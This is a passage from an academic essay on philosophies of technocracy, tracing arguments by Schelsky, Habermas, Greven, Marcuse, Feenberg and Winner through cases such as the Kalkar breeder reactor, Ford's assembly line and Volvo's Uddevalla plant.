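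Rivalry between states plays almost no part in Schelsky's argument. In a passage that Greven quotes, he lists relations between states among the things that scientific civilization changes, not among the causes of the change. He also defines the sovereign as whoever controls the most effective scientific and technical means in use within a society. As it stands, his argument would apply even to a single world state.

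This leaves a gap in the third step, because Schelsky has to explain why the state must use the most effective means. Fear of invasion gives a government a reason to choose the most effective weapons, but Schelsky relied instead on the spread of efficiency as a general value, and on the claim that modern technology needs no legitimacy because people accept it as long as it works. But voters also accept much that works badly. Governments have kept small farms and rural railway lines going at a loss for decades, and few have lost power because of it.

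### Work and interaction

Jürgen Habermas became Schelsky's best-known opponent in the debate. In *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"?*, Habermas (1968) grouped Schelsky with Ellul and Gehlen as proponents of the technocracy thesis. His reply depends on a distinction between work and interaction, two terms he used in an unusually wide sense.

Habermas used "work" to mean action that people judge by its success. It may follow technical rules based on experience, such as how long concrete must set before it can bear a load, or involve choosing the best strategy for reaching a given goal. He used "interaction" to mean action under shared norms, which define what people may expect of one another. Such a norm exists only if at least two people understand and recognize it.

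The difference is clearest when somebody breaks a rule. If a builder does not let the concrete set, her wall will crack, whatever anybody thinks of her. If she puts up a sound wall but cheats her partner, she has made no technical mistake, and she will suffer for it only if other people blame her or take her to court.

Habermas thought that work and interaction can each become more rational in their own way. Work becomes more rational when people gain more control over nature or social processes, and interaction when they can discuss their norms more freely, without anyone using power to cut the discussion short. He thought technical progress could help liberate people only if it did not replace this discussion.

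Schelsky's last step requires such a replacement. If Habermas is right, it cannot work, because improvements in technique do not answer questions about norms. For example, a better pump may bring up twice as much water, but the neighbours still have to agree on how to divide it.

Many institutions involve both work and interaction. A factory has chemical processes that succeed or fail, and it also has rules about who may give orders to whom. Honneth, in *The Critique of Power*, finds two competing models of social change in Habermas's writings. One comes from the technocracy debate and treats work and interaction as independent. In the other, groups struggle over how to interpret norms and over an unequal distribution of power. According to Honneth, Habermas came to prefer the first model. But anyone who assigns the whole economy to work will tend to overlook the power that people exercise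 in it, so the distinction is safer for classifying questions than institutions.

### Three models of expert and politician

Habermas had already applied a similar distinction to government in the essay *Verwissenschaftlichte Politik und öffentliche Meinung* ("The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion"), which Sager (2007) dates to 1963. The essay describes three ways experts and politicians can work together. The example of a minister who wants fewer road deaths can illustrate them.

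- **Decisionistic model.** The minister decides to halve the number of deaths, and engineers look for the cheapest way to do it. This is roughly Max Weber's view, in which politicians choose between values that nobody can justify by argument and experts supply the means.
- **Technocratic model.** The engineers determine the best speed limit for each road, and the minister signs the order. This is Schelsky's technical state.
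- **Pragmatistic model.** The engineers report that halving the deaths would require low limits everywhere. Villagers welcome this and commuters object, so the minister asks what lower limits near schools alone would achieve, and then reconsiders the target.

Habermas preferred the pragmatistic model, which he based on the work of the American philosopher John Dewey. He objected to the decisionistic model because people do argue about their values, and often change them when they learn what they would have to give up to reach a goal. The technocratic model fails in the opposite way, by treating the choice of a goal as if research could settle it. He conceded that the pragmatistic model needs a public that takes part in the discussion, and thought West Germany largely lacked one.

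Sager tested the three models on the alcohol prevention policies of the Swiss cantons. In the prevailing combination, the administration dominates and has close ties to scientists. These officials do not fit easily into any of the models, because they are neither independent experts nor elected politicians. They may prepare a decision so thoroughly that the minister can do little but sign it. From outside, this would resemble the technical state, even though the officials would have been making choices throughout.

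### Technocratic consciousness

In the 1968 essay, Habermas also tries to explain why citizens might accept a politics without discussion. He argues that defenders of capitalism in the nineteenth century justified it as a system of fair exchange between free individuals. Economic crises made this hard to believe, and governments began to intervene. They then had to justify themselves by providing growth, secure jobs and a minimum of welfare.

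Habermas relied here on the sociologist Claus Offe, who argued that politics was turning into a series of measures to avert dangers to the economic system. Such tasks are technical, so officials can carry them out without public debate. Debate might even disrupt this work, because people could start to ask whether they wanted this system at all. This kind of politics leaves out "practical" questions, by which Habermas meant questions about how people should live together.

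Technocratic consciousness is the belief that political questions are technical ones and need no public debate. Habermas argued that this belief seems plausible because economic growth does depend on science and technology. Technical progress then seems to follow its own logic and to produce Sachzwänge (objective constraints) that governments can only obey. On this view, voters can only choose between rival teams of administrators. Habermas rejected this picture, writing that social interests still determine the direction and speed of technical progress. People fail to notice these interests because they coincide so closely with an interest in maintaining the whole system.

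Schelsky attributes the loss of choice to efficiency and the further requirements of technology, while Habermas mainly holds that the choice exists but is concealed. Habermas does not consider concealment a full explanation, however. He mentions that capitalism has always pressed firms to raise productivity with new techniques, and that the state's research contracts went primarily to military projects. These pressures would remain even if every citizen saw through the ideology.

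Habermas considered technocratic consciousness harder to criticize than earlier ideologies. The ideal of fair exchange contained a promise of justice, and Marx could compare that promise with the lives of factory workers. A government that promises only a working economy is not open to this kind of criticism, particularly if it delivers higher incomes and more free time.

Habermas also asked where the tendency might lead. He found many techniques for controlling behaviour, such as new means of surveillance and mood-altering drugs, among the first fifty items on a list of likely inventions that the American futurist Herman Kahn had published in 1967. With enough of these techniques, rulers could steer people directly instead of appealing to norms that people can question. Habermas called the forecast highly controversial and did not claim that such a society was possible.

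The evidence for technocratic consciousness is thin. Habermas acknowledged in a note that he knew of no survey measuring how widespread it was. He expected that at first only students and school pupils would challenge it, since their comfortable upbringing had made them less willing to compete for status. But farmers and wine growers were not too depoliticized to question the nuclear power station planned at Wyhl in south-western Germany, and they were among those who occupied the site in February 1975.

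### Greven's objections

The phrase "technical state" had become commonplace by the time Greven spoke at the German sociologists' congress in 1986. He rejected Schelsky's thesis as false and called it an ideology that protects those in power. He was surprised that Schelsky, who otherwise insisted on empirical sociology, had never tested his main premise that technology develops by its own logic and that its social and political effects follow.

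The thesis is harder to test if parliaments and parties can survive as empty shells, without influence, because their existence is then no evidence against it. Restrictions on technology are also weak evidence against it. Haring points out that Germany severely limited embryonic stem cell research for ethical reasons, but adds that Schelsky would probably have called the limits temporary and could have cited their later relaxation. No restriction can refute Schelsky unless he says how long it has to last.

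A fairer test is whether policy changes when the government does. A German coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Conservatives and Liberals extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision within months of the accident at Fukushima. France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power throughout. The physics was the same in both countries, so it cannot explain why their policies differed.

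Greven's other main objection is that technology does not end conflicts over distribution. Every society has to decide which values will bind everyone and how to share out scarce goods, and Greven found that the literature on the technical state gave no argument that modern technology had changed this. Lenin did have such an argument because, as Lübbe explains, he expected industry to produce so much that people could take whatever they needed, which would leave the state with nothing to distribute. Schelsky offered no such prospect, although his model depends on it just as much.

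Greven adds that Schelsky misunderstood what democracy would lose. Democracy is a procedure that lets people with different interests and convictions try to influence the result. It never depended on a single popular will that technical necessity could replace.

Greven also explains why the thesis is popular. Politicians and managers bargain over decisions in private and then present the outcome as the only reasonable one. People outside, including sociologists, see only a result they cannot change and mistake it for a necessity. This explanation is more specific than Habermas's because it predicts that people will stop believing in Sachzwänge once they take part in decisions themselves. Greven did not test this prediction, though it is testable.

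In Greven's view, radical critics of technology made a similar mistake when they argued that some risks were so incalculable that ordinary majorities had no right to accept them. He did not deny the dangers, but he replied that somebody still has to decide whether to take such a risk, and that no kind of problem removes the need for a decision.

Greven exaggerates in the other direction when he says that political questions have no right or wrong answers, only answers that benefit some people more than others. A ministry that underestimates the height of a flood has made a mistake, which can kill even people who profited from the cheaper dam. Greven is more convincing when he argues that Habermas, in his later work *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), leaves the economy and the administration to a technical rationality that nobody may question any more, and so concedes half of Schelsky's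 case. This criticism does not apply to the 1968 essay, where Habermas still treats the organization of society as a whole as a matter for discussion.

*Schelskys Theorie des technischen Staates* (1987), another paper from the same congress, is more favorable to Schelsky. It treats his theory as a useful guide to research, for example on how technology affects people's motives and the standards by which they act. But it finds that he did not directly indicate what new forms of social control would replace the old ones.

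### The reactor at Kalkar

One of Greven's examples was a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. Construction had begun in 1973, and the reactor was nearly ready for operation when he spoke. It was a fast breeder, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. Its supporters argued that demand for electricity was growing quickly and that uranium would run short. In Schelsky's terms, a country that depends on electricity had a problem, engineers had found the most effective solution, and the state had to build it.

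The argument relied heavily on the forecast of demand. West German electricity consumption had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, a rate that would nearly quadruple it in twenty years. At 2 per cent, it would grow by only about half over the same period. Engineers can estimate the growth rate for a given electricity price and insulation standard, but governments influence both. If forecasters take present policy for granted, they therefore turn it into a Sachzwang.

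Habermas's distinction separates the questions as follows.

| Subject | What experts can find out | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | How much electricity people will use at a given price | Whether to raise the price or subsidize insulation |
| Fuel | How much uranium a breeder saves | How much to pay for depending less on imports |
| Safety | How likely a serious accident is, within a margin of error | How unlikely it has to be, and who should live with the risk |
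| Plutonium | How much material needs guarding | How closely the police may watch workers and neighbours |

The Federal Constitutional Court made a similar distinction in August 1978, when it ruled on the reactor's licence. It held that the fundamental decision for or against nuclear power belongs to parliament. It also required the authorities to rule out accidents as far as practical reason allows, a limit that measurement could not determine, and held that all citizens must bear the remaining uncertainty.

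In 1980 a parliamentary commission of politicians and outside experts described four possible paths for West Germany's energy supply up to 2030, two with nuclear power and two without. It compared their effects on the economy, the environment, society and other countries. The experts worked out several options, which counts against Schelsky's expectation that better expertise would leave politicians with fewer. Their work came close to the pragmatistic model because it connected each technical path with a way of living, including how much energy people would have to save.

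Parliament approved the operation of the reactor in December 1982, shortly after a change of government in Bonn. The conservative federal government wanted to go ahead, but the Social Democratic government of North Rhine-Westphalia withheld the final licence for years, although both had access to the same safety reports. The federal government abandoned the project in 1991, after it had cost about 7 billion marks.

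Schelsky could reply that technical facts decided the outcome in the end, since uranium had stayed cheap and demand had grown more slowly than forecast. He would be partly right, because the breeder would have been much harder to abandon if the country had been running out of fuel. This supports a weaker version of his thesis, that once a society has settled its aims and depends on certain systems, the facts can rule out most of its options and give great influence to the people who know them. But his full thesis requires the facts to determine the aims as well, and at Kalkar they did not. Habermas's distinction holds up better, because it identifies what the two governments still disagreed about after reading the same reports. His claim that technocratic consciousness had removed such arguments from public debate does not fit this case, since a court, a parliamentary commission and tens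 of thousands of demonstrators took up the practical questions.

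## Marcuse on technological rationality as domination

Habermas dedicated his 1968 essay to Herbert Marcuse on his seventieth birthday, although much of it argues against him. Both men thought that technical language hides political choices, but Marcuse went further. In 1941 he still thought technology could serve either side. He later came to believe that technical reasoning itself serves those in power, however they use it.

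### How reason became compliance

Marcuse (1941), in *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, starts from a sixteenth- and seventeenth-century ideal that a rational person should work out for herself how to live and reject any custom or authority that reason could not justify. This made people critical of their society. Marcuse thought the ideal suited an economy of independent producers, whose achievements were largely their own. Mechanization then favoured the firms with the most equipment, which gained control of weaker competitors. Employees still needed intelligence, but they used it to find the best means to goals somebody else had set.

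Marcuse used "technological rationality" for a way of thinking that is concerned only with effective means and thereby serves existing power. He called machines and the organizations that run them the "apparatus," and argued that people had come to seem reasonable when they efficiently did what the apparatus required.

One of Marcuse's examples is a driver who plans a long journey from a highway map. Signs show her where to turn and stop, and there is parking where the view is best. The advice is good and nobody forces her to take it, but anyone who insisted on ignoring it would look like a crank. The example is less alarming than Marcuse intended, because a driver who follows signs to a town she has chosen is using the road for her own purpose. She has lost something only if the road builders have also decided which towns she can reach.

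Marcuse's discussion of Frederick Winslow Taylor is more convincing. Taylor claimed that scientific management replaced the employer's arbitrary power with natural laws that bound employers and workers equally and settled every complaint. Marcuse called the system a means of "streamlined autocracy". Under it, a worker who objects to the pace seems to be disputing a measurement instead of an order. But a stopwatch measures only how fast she can work, not how fast she should work or who should keep the gain.

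Marcuse also quotes Thorstein Veblen's remark that any technological advantage one competitor gains becomes a necessity to the others, "on pain of defeat". This applies the rivalry argument to firms, and it explains some compliance without assuming any change in how people reason. A manager may think Taylor's methods are cruel but adopt them because a competitor has.

The 1941 essay is nevertheless hopeful. Nazi Germany had shown that an efficient economy could serve terror, but Marcuse held that technics "by itself" could also promote liberty. Machines might reduce the time people spend on necessary work. Standardized jobs might let people exchange roles, and public officials under democratic control could protect citizens from private interests. He also warned that enemies of technology helped dictators.

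### Comfort and opposition

In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) describes a society that controls its members with "Technology rather than Terror". He calls it one-dimensional because people no longer compare their lives with a fundamentally different way of living. They either dismiss ideas that go beyond the existing order or reinterpret them to fit it.

In Marcuse's account, rising comfort largely explains why workers stop opposing the system. Marx's factory worker had an obvious reason to oppose it, since he produced its luxuries and lived in poverty. By the 1960s a worker might watch the same television programme as his boss and holiday in the same resort. Marcuse grants that this is a better life than before, but he thinks the improvement itself makes protest seem pointless, even neurotic.

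One of Marcuse's examples is the Caltex oil refinery at Ambès in France, where workers had secure benefits and felt attached to the firm. Their delegates examined the accounts as carefully as shareholders would, and the unions agreed to postpone wage claims when the company needed to invest. But in the same passage, managers became uneasy when the delegates questioned unfavourable contracts and proposed their own economic policies. Workers who identified with the refinery had also acquired the knowledge to challenge its management, which one would not expect from his account.

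Marcuse explains contentment partly by "false" needs, which particular interests impose on people and which perpetuate toil, aggression and injustice, even though satisfying them may be very pleasant. He says that individuals must finally judge which of their needs are true, but he accepts their answer only if they are free from manipulation, and he rejects any tribunal that would answer for them. This leaves nobody who can apply the distinction. People's reports that they love their cars therefore cannot refute him, although reports that they hate them seem to support his view.

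The demands that comfortable people make are better evidence. West German metalworkers campaigned for shorter hours from the mid-1950s, during a boom, and had won a forty-hour week by 1967. Prosperity had not stopped them from wanting free time, which Marcuse thought the system withheld. In May 1968 millions of French workers went on strike after years of rising wages. Most returned to work in June with higher pay and the same political system. Marcuse could accommodate both the strike and its end, since he says in his introduction that he will vacillate between two hypotheses: that advanced industrial society can contain fundamental change, and that forces exist which may break it open. This is candid, but it makes his general forecast very hard to refute.

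### The permanent enemy

In Marcuse's account, this society is held together both by comfort and by the Cold War enemy, who threatens in peace as much as in war. Fear of communism brings the political parties closer together, and military orders provide jobs. Marcuse cites a 1963 report in which American unions and corporations lobby together for missile contracts, which makes it hard for a union to persuade missile workers that their employer is an opponent.

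Marcuse thinks that the use of high productivity to prevent social change depends on the enemy, but that the productivity itself does not. This is close to Mumford's view of the Cold War as a device for expanding the megamachine, but Marcuse also treats the rivalry as a real pressure on both governments, one that could loosen control as well as tighten it. He expected that the power of total administration might allow the Soviet Union to automate its industry faster, and that this would compel Western firms to speed up as well, against the resistance of organized labour. The Soviet need to match Western living standards might in turn prevail over officials who wanted to keep their privileges.

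The Soviet enemy disappeared in 1991, and no mass movement for a fundamentally different society followed in the West. Comfort alone may have been enough to contain change, or most people may have compared the alternatives and preferred what they had.

### The strong and weak claims

In 1964 Marcuse no longer accepted that technology is neutral. He wrote that domination is already at work "in the concept and construction of techniques". This is his strong claim, that domination is part of technical reason itself, so people extend it by reasoning technically even if nobody misuses the result. He also makes a weaker claim, that ruling interests choose which technologies get built from the larger number that existing knowledge would allow. Feenberg, in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, traces one strand of Marcuse's thought to Marx's analysis of how capitalism adapts technology to its needs,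 and finds the other closer to Ellul and to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger.

The argument for the strong claim runs roughly as follows.

1. Since Galileo, scientists have described nature in measurable quantities and left purposes out.
2. Nature described in this way has no ends of its own and appears as mere material for people to control.
3. Modern economies treat workers similarly, as units of labour that managers count in hours.
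4. The methods that give people control over nature therefore also give some people control over others.

Marcuse knew the objection that technology is neutral because a computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist administration, and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) can serve a war party or a peace party. He replied that this very neutrality ties science to the existing society, because a method without ends of its own takes its ends from whoever is in charge.

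The reply shows only that the powerful can use technical methods, and the strong claim requires more than that. Other people can use these methods too. A factory inspector who counts crushed fingers also turns workers into numbers, and she may use those numbers to shut down the owner's press. Later in the same book, Marcuse proposes calculating the least labour that would meet everyone's vital needs, and how much care a society could give to the sick and the old. If a free society would make such calculations, quantification cannot be what dominates people, and it matters more what somebody measures and for whom.

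### What each claim predicts on an assembly line

In 1913 Henry Ford's engineers in Michigan began to move car chassis past stationary workers. Assembly time fell from more than twelve hours per chassis to about an hour and a half. The line now set the pace of work, so foremen had less need to tell workers to hurry. So many workers quit that Ford roughly doubled the basic wage in 1914. Far fewer quit after that, much as Marcuse's account of comfort would suggest.

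The two claims explain such a line differently, and both differ from the ordinary view that the machine is neutral and the only problem is who controls it.

| | Source of the control | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse view | Owners run the line for profit | New owners, who could run the same line humanely |
| Weak claim | Managers chose a design that lets them set the pace | Workers strong enough to obtain another design, using existing engineering |
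| Strong claim | Engineers treat work as quantities of motion and time | A different kind of technical reason; no redesign within the present kind is enough |

The view that domination comes from the misuse of technology is weak. In 1932 the Soviet Union opened a car plant at Nizhny Novgorod that Ford had helped to plan, and although the state owned it, its assembly line was much like those in Michigan. As Marcuse observed, nationalizing a plant does not by itself change the rationality its machinery embodies.

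Volvo's plant at Uddevalla, Sweden, which opened in 1989, helps distinguish the weak claim from the strong one because it changed the design and kept the engineering. Small teams assembled whole cars that stayed in one place during the work. Unemployment was below 2 per cent and Volvo had trouble keeping workers on ordinary lines, so workers had some of the power that is decisive under the weak claim. The company closed the plant in 1993, when car sales had slumped and unemployment had passed 8 per cent. Experts still disagree about whether Uddevalla could have matched the best conventional factories, but it built cars without needing new physics.

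A defender of the strong claim could answer that Volvo still counted the hours spent on each car, and that the teams had not chosen to make cars. Both points are true. But if all counting of hours were domination, even a cooperative that planned its own week would be dominating itself. To support the strong claim, the defender would have to show that domination persists where workers do set the goals and can alter the design.

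### A project with beneficiaries

Unlike Ellul, who blamed neither politicians nor capitalism for the technical world, Marcuse called technology a historical "project", meaning one way among others of organizing nature and people. In his account, dominant interests make the initial choice and benefit from it. The project then tends to exclude alternatives, but it could still be different because it had a beginning and serves particular interests. Abromeit therefore reads Marcuse as a Marxist for whom social and historical factors ultimately determine technology, against interpreters who stress his debt to Heidegger.

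Marcuse still sometimes sounds like Ellul. He writes that capitalists are becoming bureaucrats of a corporate machine, and that the organizers depend on the machinery as much as the people they organize. But he adds that a "technological veil" hides continuing inequality. Somebody still gains, and an investigator can check this by finding out who receives the profits and who breathes the dust. Winner later doubted that class interests explain enough, but that question can at least be tested against evidence, unlike Ellul's "technique."

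Marcuse's alternative would keep the existing technical base and rebuild it for other ends. Engineers would treat freedom from want and anxiety as technical tasks when they design a machine, not only when they decide how to use it. He also expected that science in a peaceful world would "arrive at essentially different concepts of nature and establish essentially different facts". He admitted that this might sound like a plea for "qualitative physics" and could only assert that he did not intend one.

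### Habermas's objection

Habermas replied that no such alternative science or technology was in sight. Like Schelsky, he drew on Arnold Gehlen's idea that technology makes up for weak human organs. Tools first strengthened the hands and legs, then engines replaced muscle power, and later devices took over the work of the senses and the brain. On this view, technology is a project of the whole human species, not of one class or period. As long as people have to live by their labour, they will need to control natural processes and will judge their methods by success. Habermas suspected that Marcuse wanted people to treat nature as a partner, which would apply the rules of interaction to work.

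Feenberg (1996), in *Marcuse or Habermas*, thinks this misrepresents Marcuse, who wanted engineers to respect nature's potentialities and did not recommend "chatting with nature." Marcuse also wrote that a peaceful existence presupposes the mastery of nature. The sociologist Agger (1976), in *Marcuse & Habermas on New Science*, sided with Marcuse, arguing that Marcuse's position is closer to Marx's and that Habermas's leads to mere reformism. Neither point answers the objection, because a proposal can be faithful to Marx and still describe nothing that anyone could do. To answer it, Marcuse would have had to name at least one concept or fact that a liberated science would contain and present science could not, and he never did.

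Habermas also has more to prove, because the fact that all labour aims at control over materials does not show that every design is neutral between the people involved. Ford's assembly line and Volvo's production teams both controlled steel, but gave workers very different amounts of control over their day.

### Feenberg's reply

In *Subversive Rationalization* (1992), Feenberg argues that engineers usually have several workable solutions to a problem, and that social groups decide between them. People may also redefine the problem itself. The French telephone company designed its Minitel terminal in the 1980s to give households access to databases, but many users wanted it mainly for anonymous chat, and the network became a way to meet people.

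Feenberg imagines Habermas answering that these are details of application, which leave technical principles neutral. He replies that moral principles can be used to correct their own misuse, while technical principles cannot. An employer who applies a rule of fairness to only some of her staff violates that rule. If she installs a machine that raises profits and makes the work more painful, she violates no principle of efficiency, and can even cite efficiency in her defence. Critics therefore have to examine the design itself. Feenberg would keep Habermas's limits on where technical control is appropriate, and also criticize the designs within those limits.

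This defends the weak claim well but gives up the strong one. Feenberg asks whether anyone needs a new science to build like Frank Lloyd Wright, who fitted his houses into the landscape. He thinks reformers can achieve this gradually by applying existing principles differently, and Habermas could accept nearly all of Feenberg's argument.

Feenberg still has to show, case by case, that another design would have worked at a bearable cost and that it was rejected to serve particular interests rather than because it performed worse. His best historical example is the English factory. Mill owners and economists in the nineteenth century said that industry could not survive without child labour and long hours. Parliament restricted both, and industry adapted. Owners made the shorter day more intensive, and children went to school and later brought skills that new machinery required. But the law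 applied to every mill in the country at once, so an owner who obeyed it did not lose trade to neighbouring mills, a protection Volvo lacked at Uddevalla.

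## Winner on technological imperatives and reverse adaptation

Marcuse had asked who benefits from the way engineers design a machine, but in *Autonomous Technology* Winner asked what people have to do for their machines once they depend on them, whoever benefits. He borrowed a good deal from both Ellul and Marcuse, but he wanted an explanation that did not rely on a mysterious force or a ruling class.

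### Drift

Winner takes one of his examples of drift, the build-up of unplanned consequences, from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s individual Skolts chose to replace their skis and sleds with snowmobiles, which made the yearly roundup much faster. The herders no longer had to stay with their animals through the winter, so the reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost money to buy and run. Many families sold their animals and gave up herding, and a community of near equals soon divided into rich and poor.

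In the standard picture of American politics, people who stand to lose from a change organize and bargain. Winner points out that they cannot do this if they don't yet know they will lose. By the time they find out, they can only ask for compensation.

Winner also denies that these consequences are pure accidents. They are "not not intended", because the people who introduce a technology seldom plan to prevent them. Some effects are unforeseeable, and the first Skolt with a snowmobile had nobody to learn from. But a neighbouring community a few years later could have gone to see the effects, and cities could have measured and limited their rising noise before it threatened people's health.

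Winner quotes two scientists who saw no point in holding back a discovery. Werner Heisenberg was a prisoner of the Allies with Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, when they heard about Hiroshima in August 1945. Heisenberg argued that Hahn bore no special guilt, since Fermi or Joliot might have found fission a few years later. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1947 that suppressing his work would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers.

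Heisenberg overlooks the dates in his argument. Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. If Fermi had discovered it in 1942 instead, the United States could hardly have built a bomb before the war ended. Even if somebody else will eventually do the same thing, the delay can matter a great deal.

### What a technology requires

The new inequality among the Skolts was a side effect of the snowmobile, whereas petrol and spare parts were required to run it. Winner's technological imperative consists of such requirements. Anyone who has chosen a means must also supply "the entire set of means to the means".

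Some of these requirements are instrumental, meaning that the apparatus does not work without them. An electric lamp needs wiring, a transformer, a power line and a generator, all built to compatible standards, and people who can repair them. Others are economic and concern resources such as coal, labour and capital. A new technology can make something scarce that nobody had thought of as a resource. Winner remarks that there was no shortage of hearts until surgeons could transplant them.

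Meeting one requirement can also create others. Winner quotes the historian David Landes on the industrial revolution, in which textile machines needed steam engines, the engines needed coal and iron, and transporting all these goods required railways, which needed more coal and iron. Sometimes people meet the requirements before the technology arrives. Governments that want to industrialize study countries that have already done so, then change schools, laws and even family life in preparation.

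Winner argues that a technological imperative also acquires moral force. Once people cook, heat and work with electricity, anyone who opposes a new power station seems malicious or mad. He compares having a technology to having a child, because in both cases a single decision brings years of obligations that people could not fully foresee.

The distinction between instrumental and economic requirements is more useful than Winner makes it, because economic requirements are usually easier to reduce. A lamp needs a circuit to give any light, but the amount of coal it needs depends on how efficient it is and how long people leave it on. Winner overlooks this when he writes that people must build "as many power plants as are necessary to take care of the need." American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year in the 1960s, but by only 2 to 3 per cent a year in the decade after 1973, as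 prices rose. Utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors they had ordered, and supply still met demand.

People can also meet the same requirement in different ways. Cars need roads, for example, but a city can provide them without building a motorway through its centre.

A technological imperative lapses when people replace the technology that imposed it. London's trams needed tracks, depots and electric power, and the city supplied them for half a century. It closed the network in 1952 and put passengers on buses. Londoners still wanted to get to work, but the city no longer had to maintain tramlines.

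Switching may still be expensive. Suppose a city spends 30 million a year on an old heating network, and a new one would cost 60 million to install and 20 million a year to run. Ignoring interest, the new network would pay for itself after six years, but a council that faces an election in four may sincerely say that it has to keep repairing the old pipes. The old network does need the repairs, but the council has to keep making them partly because it is unwilling to wait six years to recover the cost of replacement.

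### Reverse adaptation

With a technological imperative, the original goal stays the same. People want light, so they build power stations. Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for cases in which the goal changes to suit the available means.

Winner first describes reverse adaptation in individuals. A general wish to get around becomes a wish for a car and the roads and fuel it needs. People also apply the standards of the workplace to the rest of their lives. Speed-reading courses, for example, judged reading by how much information a person absorbed per minute, whereas Nietzsche had advised readers to take a walk and think about what they had read.

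Winner's best example of this kind is the multiple-choice examination for entry to American colleges. Because it didn't test writing, schools neglected writing. An official of the testing organization said teachers had warned that schools would not value writing unless the examination required it. But these teachers had evidently not forgotten why writing mattered. They were responding to what colleges rewarded, so changing the examination might have been enough to change their teaching. Reverse adaptation is deeper when people no longer remember the earlier goal.

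Winner's argument about large systems is more original. A big technical organization depends on suppliers, customers and laws, any of which may change, so its managers try to control as much as possible. The public's freedom to decide it wants something else is another source of uncertainty, so managers try to control that too. Winner lists five ways they do this.

1. They control their markets. Here Winner follows Galbraith, who argued that firms planning years ahead cannot leave supplies and sales to chance. They buy their suppliers, use their size to set prices, or sign long contracts. In 1926, for example, General Motors bought out Fisher Body, which made bodies for its cars.
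2. They influence the officials who are supposed to regulate them. Railways, oil companies and utilities came to dominate the American commissions that set their rules. Public bodies do this as well, and Winner mentions the Army Corps of Engineers.
3. They look for a new mission when the old one ends. After the moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, new aircraft and flights to the planets. Whatever the project, its main argument was that the country should not break up such a capable team.
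4. They promote the needs that they serve. Manufacturers advertise until people want what the factories are ready to produce.
5. They discover or create a crisis, usually a threat or a shortage. American power companies warned of an energy crisis while they were still spending millions to advertise appliances that used a lot of electricity.

Winner often writes as if the systems made these decisions, but he says he means large organizations with people "fully present, acting, and thinking". At NASA, for instance, the engineers wanted to keep their jobs, the contractors wanted orders, and Houston wanted the payroll.

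Winner improves on Marcuse, who called some consumer needs false. He accepts that a man who says he must have an automatic garage door opener really does want one, and objects only that the want is not independent of the firms that profit from it. The critic then doesn't have to judge which desires are genuine, and can check the objection by asking whether people wanted the product before the advertising began. Winner admits that societies have always shaped their members' needs, so his case depends on the claim that firms now do so far more deliberately.

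### Two defence systems

Winner's most important example of a useful crisis is military. If Congress loses interest in new weapons, the Department of Defense can produce intelligence of a "gap" in exactly that area. He writes that this works best when defence systems on two continents can each justify their growth by the other's activities, an arrangement he calls "the perfect circle".

The rivalry argument takes the danger as given, but in the perfect circle, as in Mumford's account of the Cold War, organizations create part of the danger they are supposed to meet.

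A calculation with invented numbers shows how much overestimating a rival's defence spending could raise a state's own. Suppose each of two states would spend 20 on defence if it had no rival, and adds half of whatever it believes the rival spends. If both estimate correctly, each ends up spending 40, which is 20 plus half of 40. If each defence ministry overstates the other state's spending by half, each state adds three quarters of what the other really spends, and spending settles at 80 each. If both ministries report double the true figure, spending rises without limit.

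An exaggeration of 50 per cent therefore doubles the real danger, and each ministry can truthfully report that the enemy now spends twice as much as before. But even with honest estimates, both states spend 40 instead of 20. The circle enlarges an existing rivalry, which correct information alone would not end.

The supposed missile gap is some evidence that people's estimates follow their interests. The US Air Force, which would operate most of America's long-range missiles, expected the Soviet Union to have far more of them than the army and navy expected. The army and navy were competing with the air force for money, so they also had a reason to prefer a low figure. Where a rivalry depends partly on such estimates, a government can reduce the pressure without its rival's consent by getting them from people whose budgets do not depend on the answer.

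### The state and the meaning of technocracy

Winner disagrees with Ellul's expectation that a central state would coordinate all the large technical systems. He accepts that big organizations absorb smaller ones and usually direct their own operations from the centre. But he argues that organizations able to manage their own markets and regulators are strong enough to resist a central planner. They ask the government for money, contracts and favourable rules, and do not necessarily give up control in return.

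The American telephone system fits neither Winner's account nor Ellul's very well. AT&T, which ran most of the system for much of the twentieth century, settled an antitrust case with the government in 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies two years later. Winner's theory would not lead one to expect the state to prevail over one of the largest technical organizations in the world. But the state used its power to split the organization up, whereas Ellul expected ever closer coordination. Calls still went through because the separate companies kept their lines connected.

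Winner also redefines technocracy, which usually means rule by experts. He thinks "what governs" matters more than who does. He uses the term for decisions that any intelligent person in power would have to make, given accurate information about the technologies society already depends on. These decisions require no special training, since a senator or a voter can see that a city needs electricity. They are part of ordinary politics, where people consider them simply realistic.

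This resembles Schelsky's technical state, in which nobody rules. But Schelsky bases his argument on the discovery of the best means for each task, while Winner bases his on the upkeep of existing systems, even badly designed ones.

The redefinition has a serious weakness, because it covers both technological imperatives and reverse adaptation, while Winner's phrase about accurate information fits only the imperatives. If a city will run out of power next winter, an informed mayor has to act. If the power company has exaggerated the shortage in order to expand, an informed mayor could refuse. Reverse adaptation often works because the people in office lack accurate information.

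### The answer to Marxists

A Marxist could object that Winner has mistaken the power of a class for technical requirements. Winner replies that people of any class who took charge of the same technologies would have to take roughly the same steps, and his main evidence is the Soviet Union.

In *State and Revolution*, written just before the Bolsheviks took power in 1917, Lenin expected workers to run industry and take turns at administration. He thought capitalism had made this possible by simplifying office work until anyone who could read, write and do basic arithmetic could manage it. He expected further technical progress to eventually end the division between mental and physical labour. In 1918 he urged the new government to adopt Taylor's methods, although he called them partly a "refined brutality".

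Winner thinks these aims were incompatible. Advanced industry needed more specialists and more levels of supervision, so technical progress led away from the equality it was supposed to bring. The Soviet Union did well at growth, productivity, military strength and other goals of what he calls a "technological maintenance state", but failed at the goals that had made it revolutionary.

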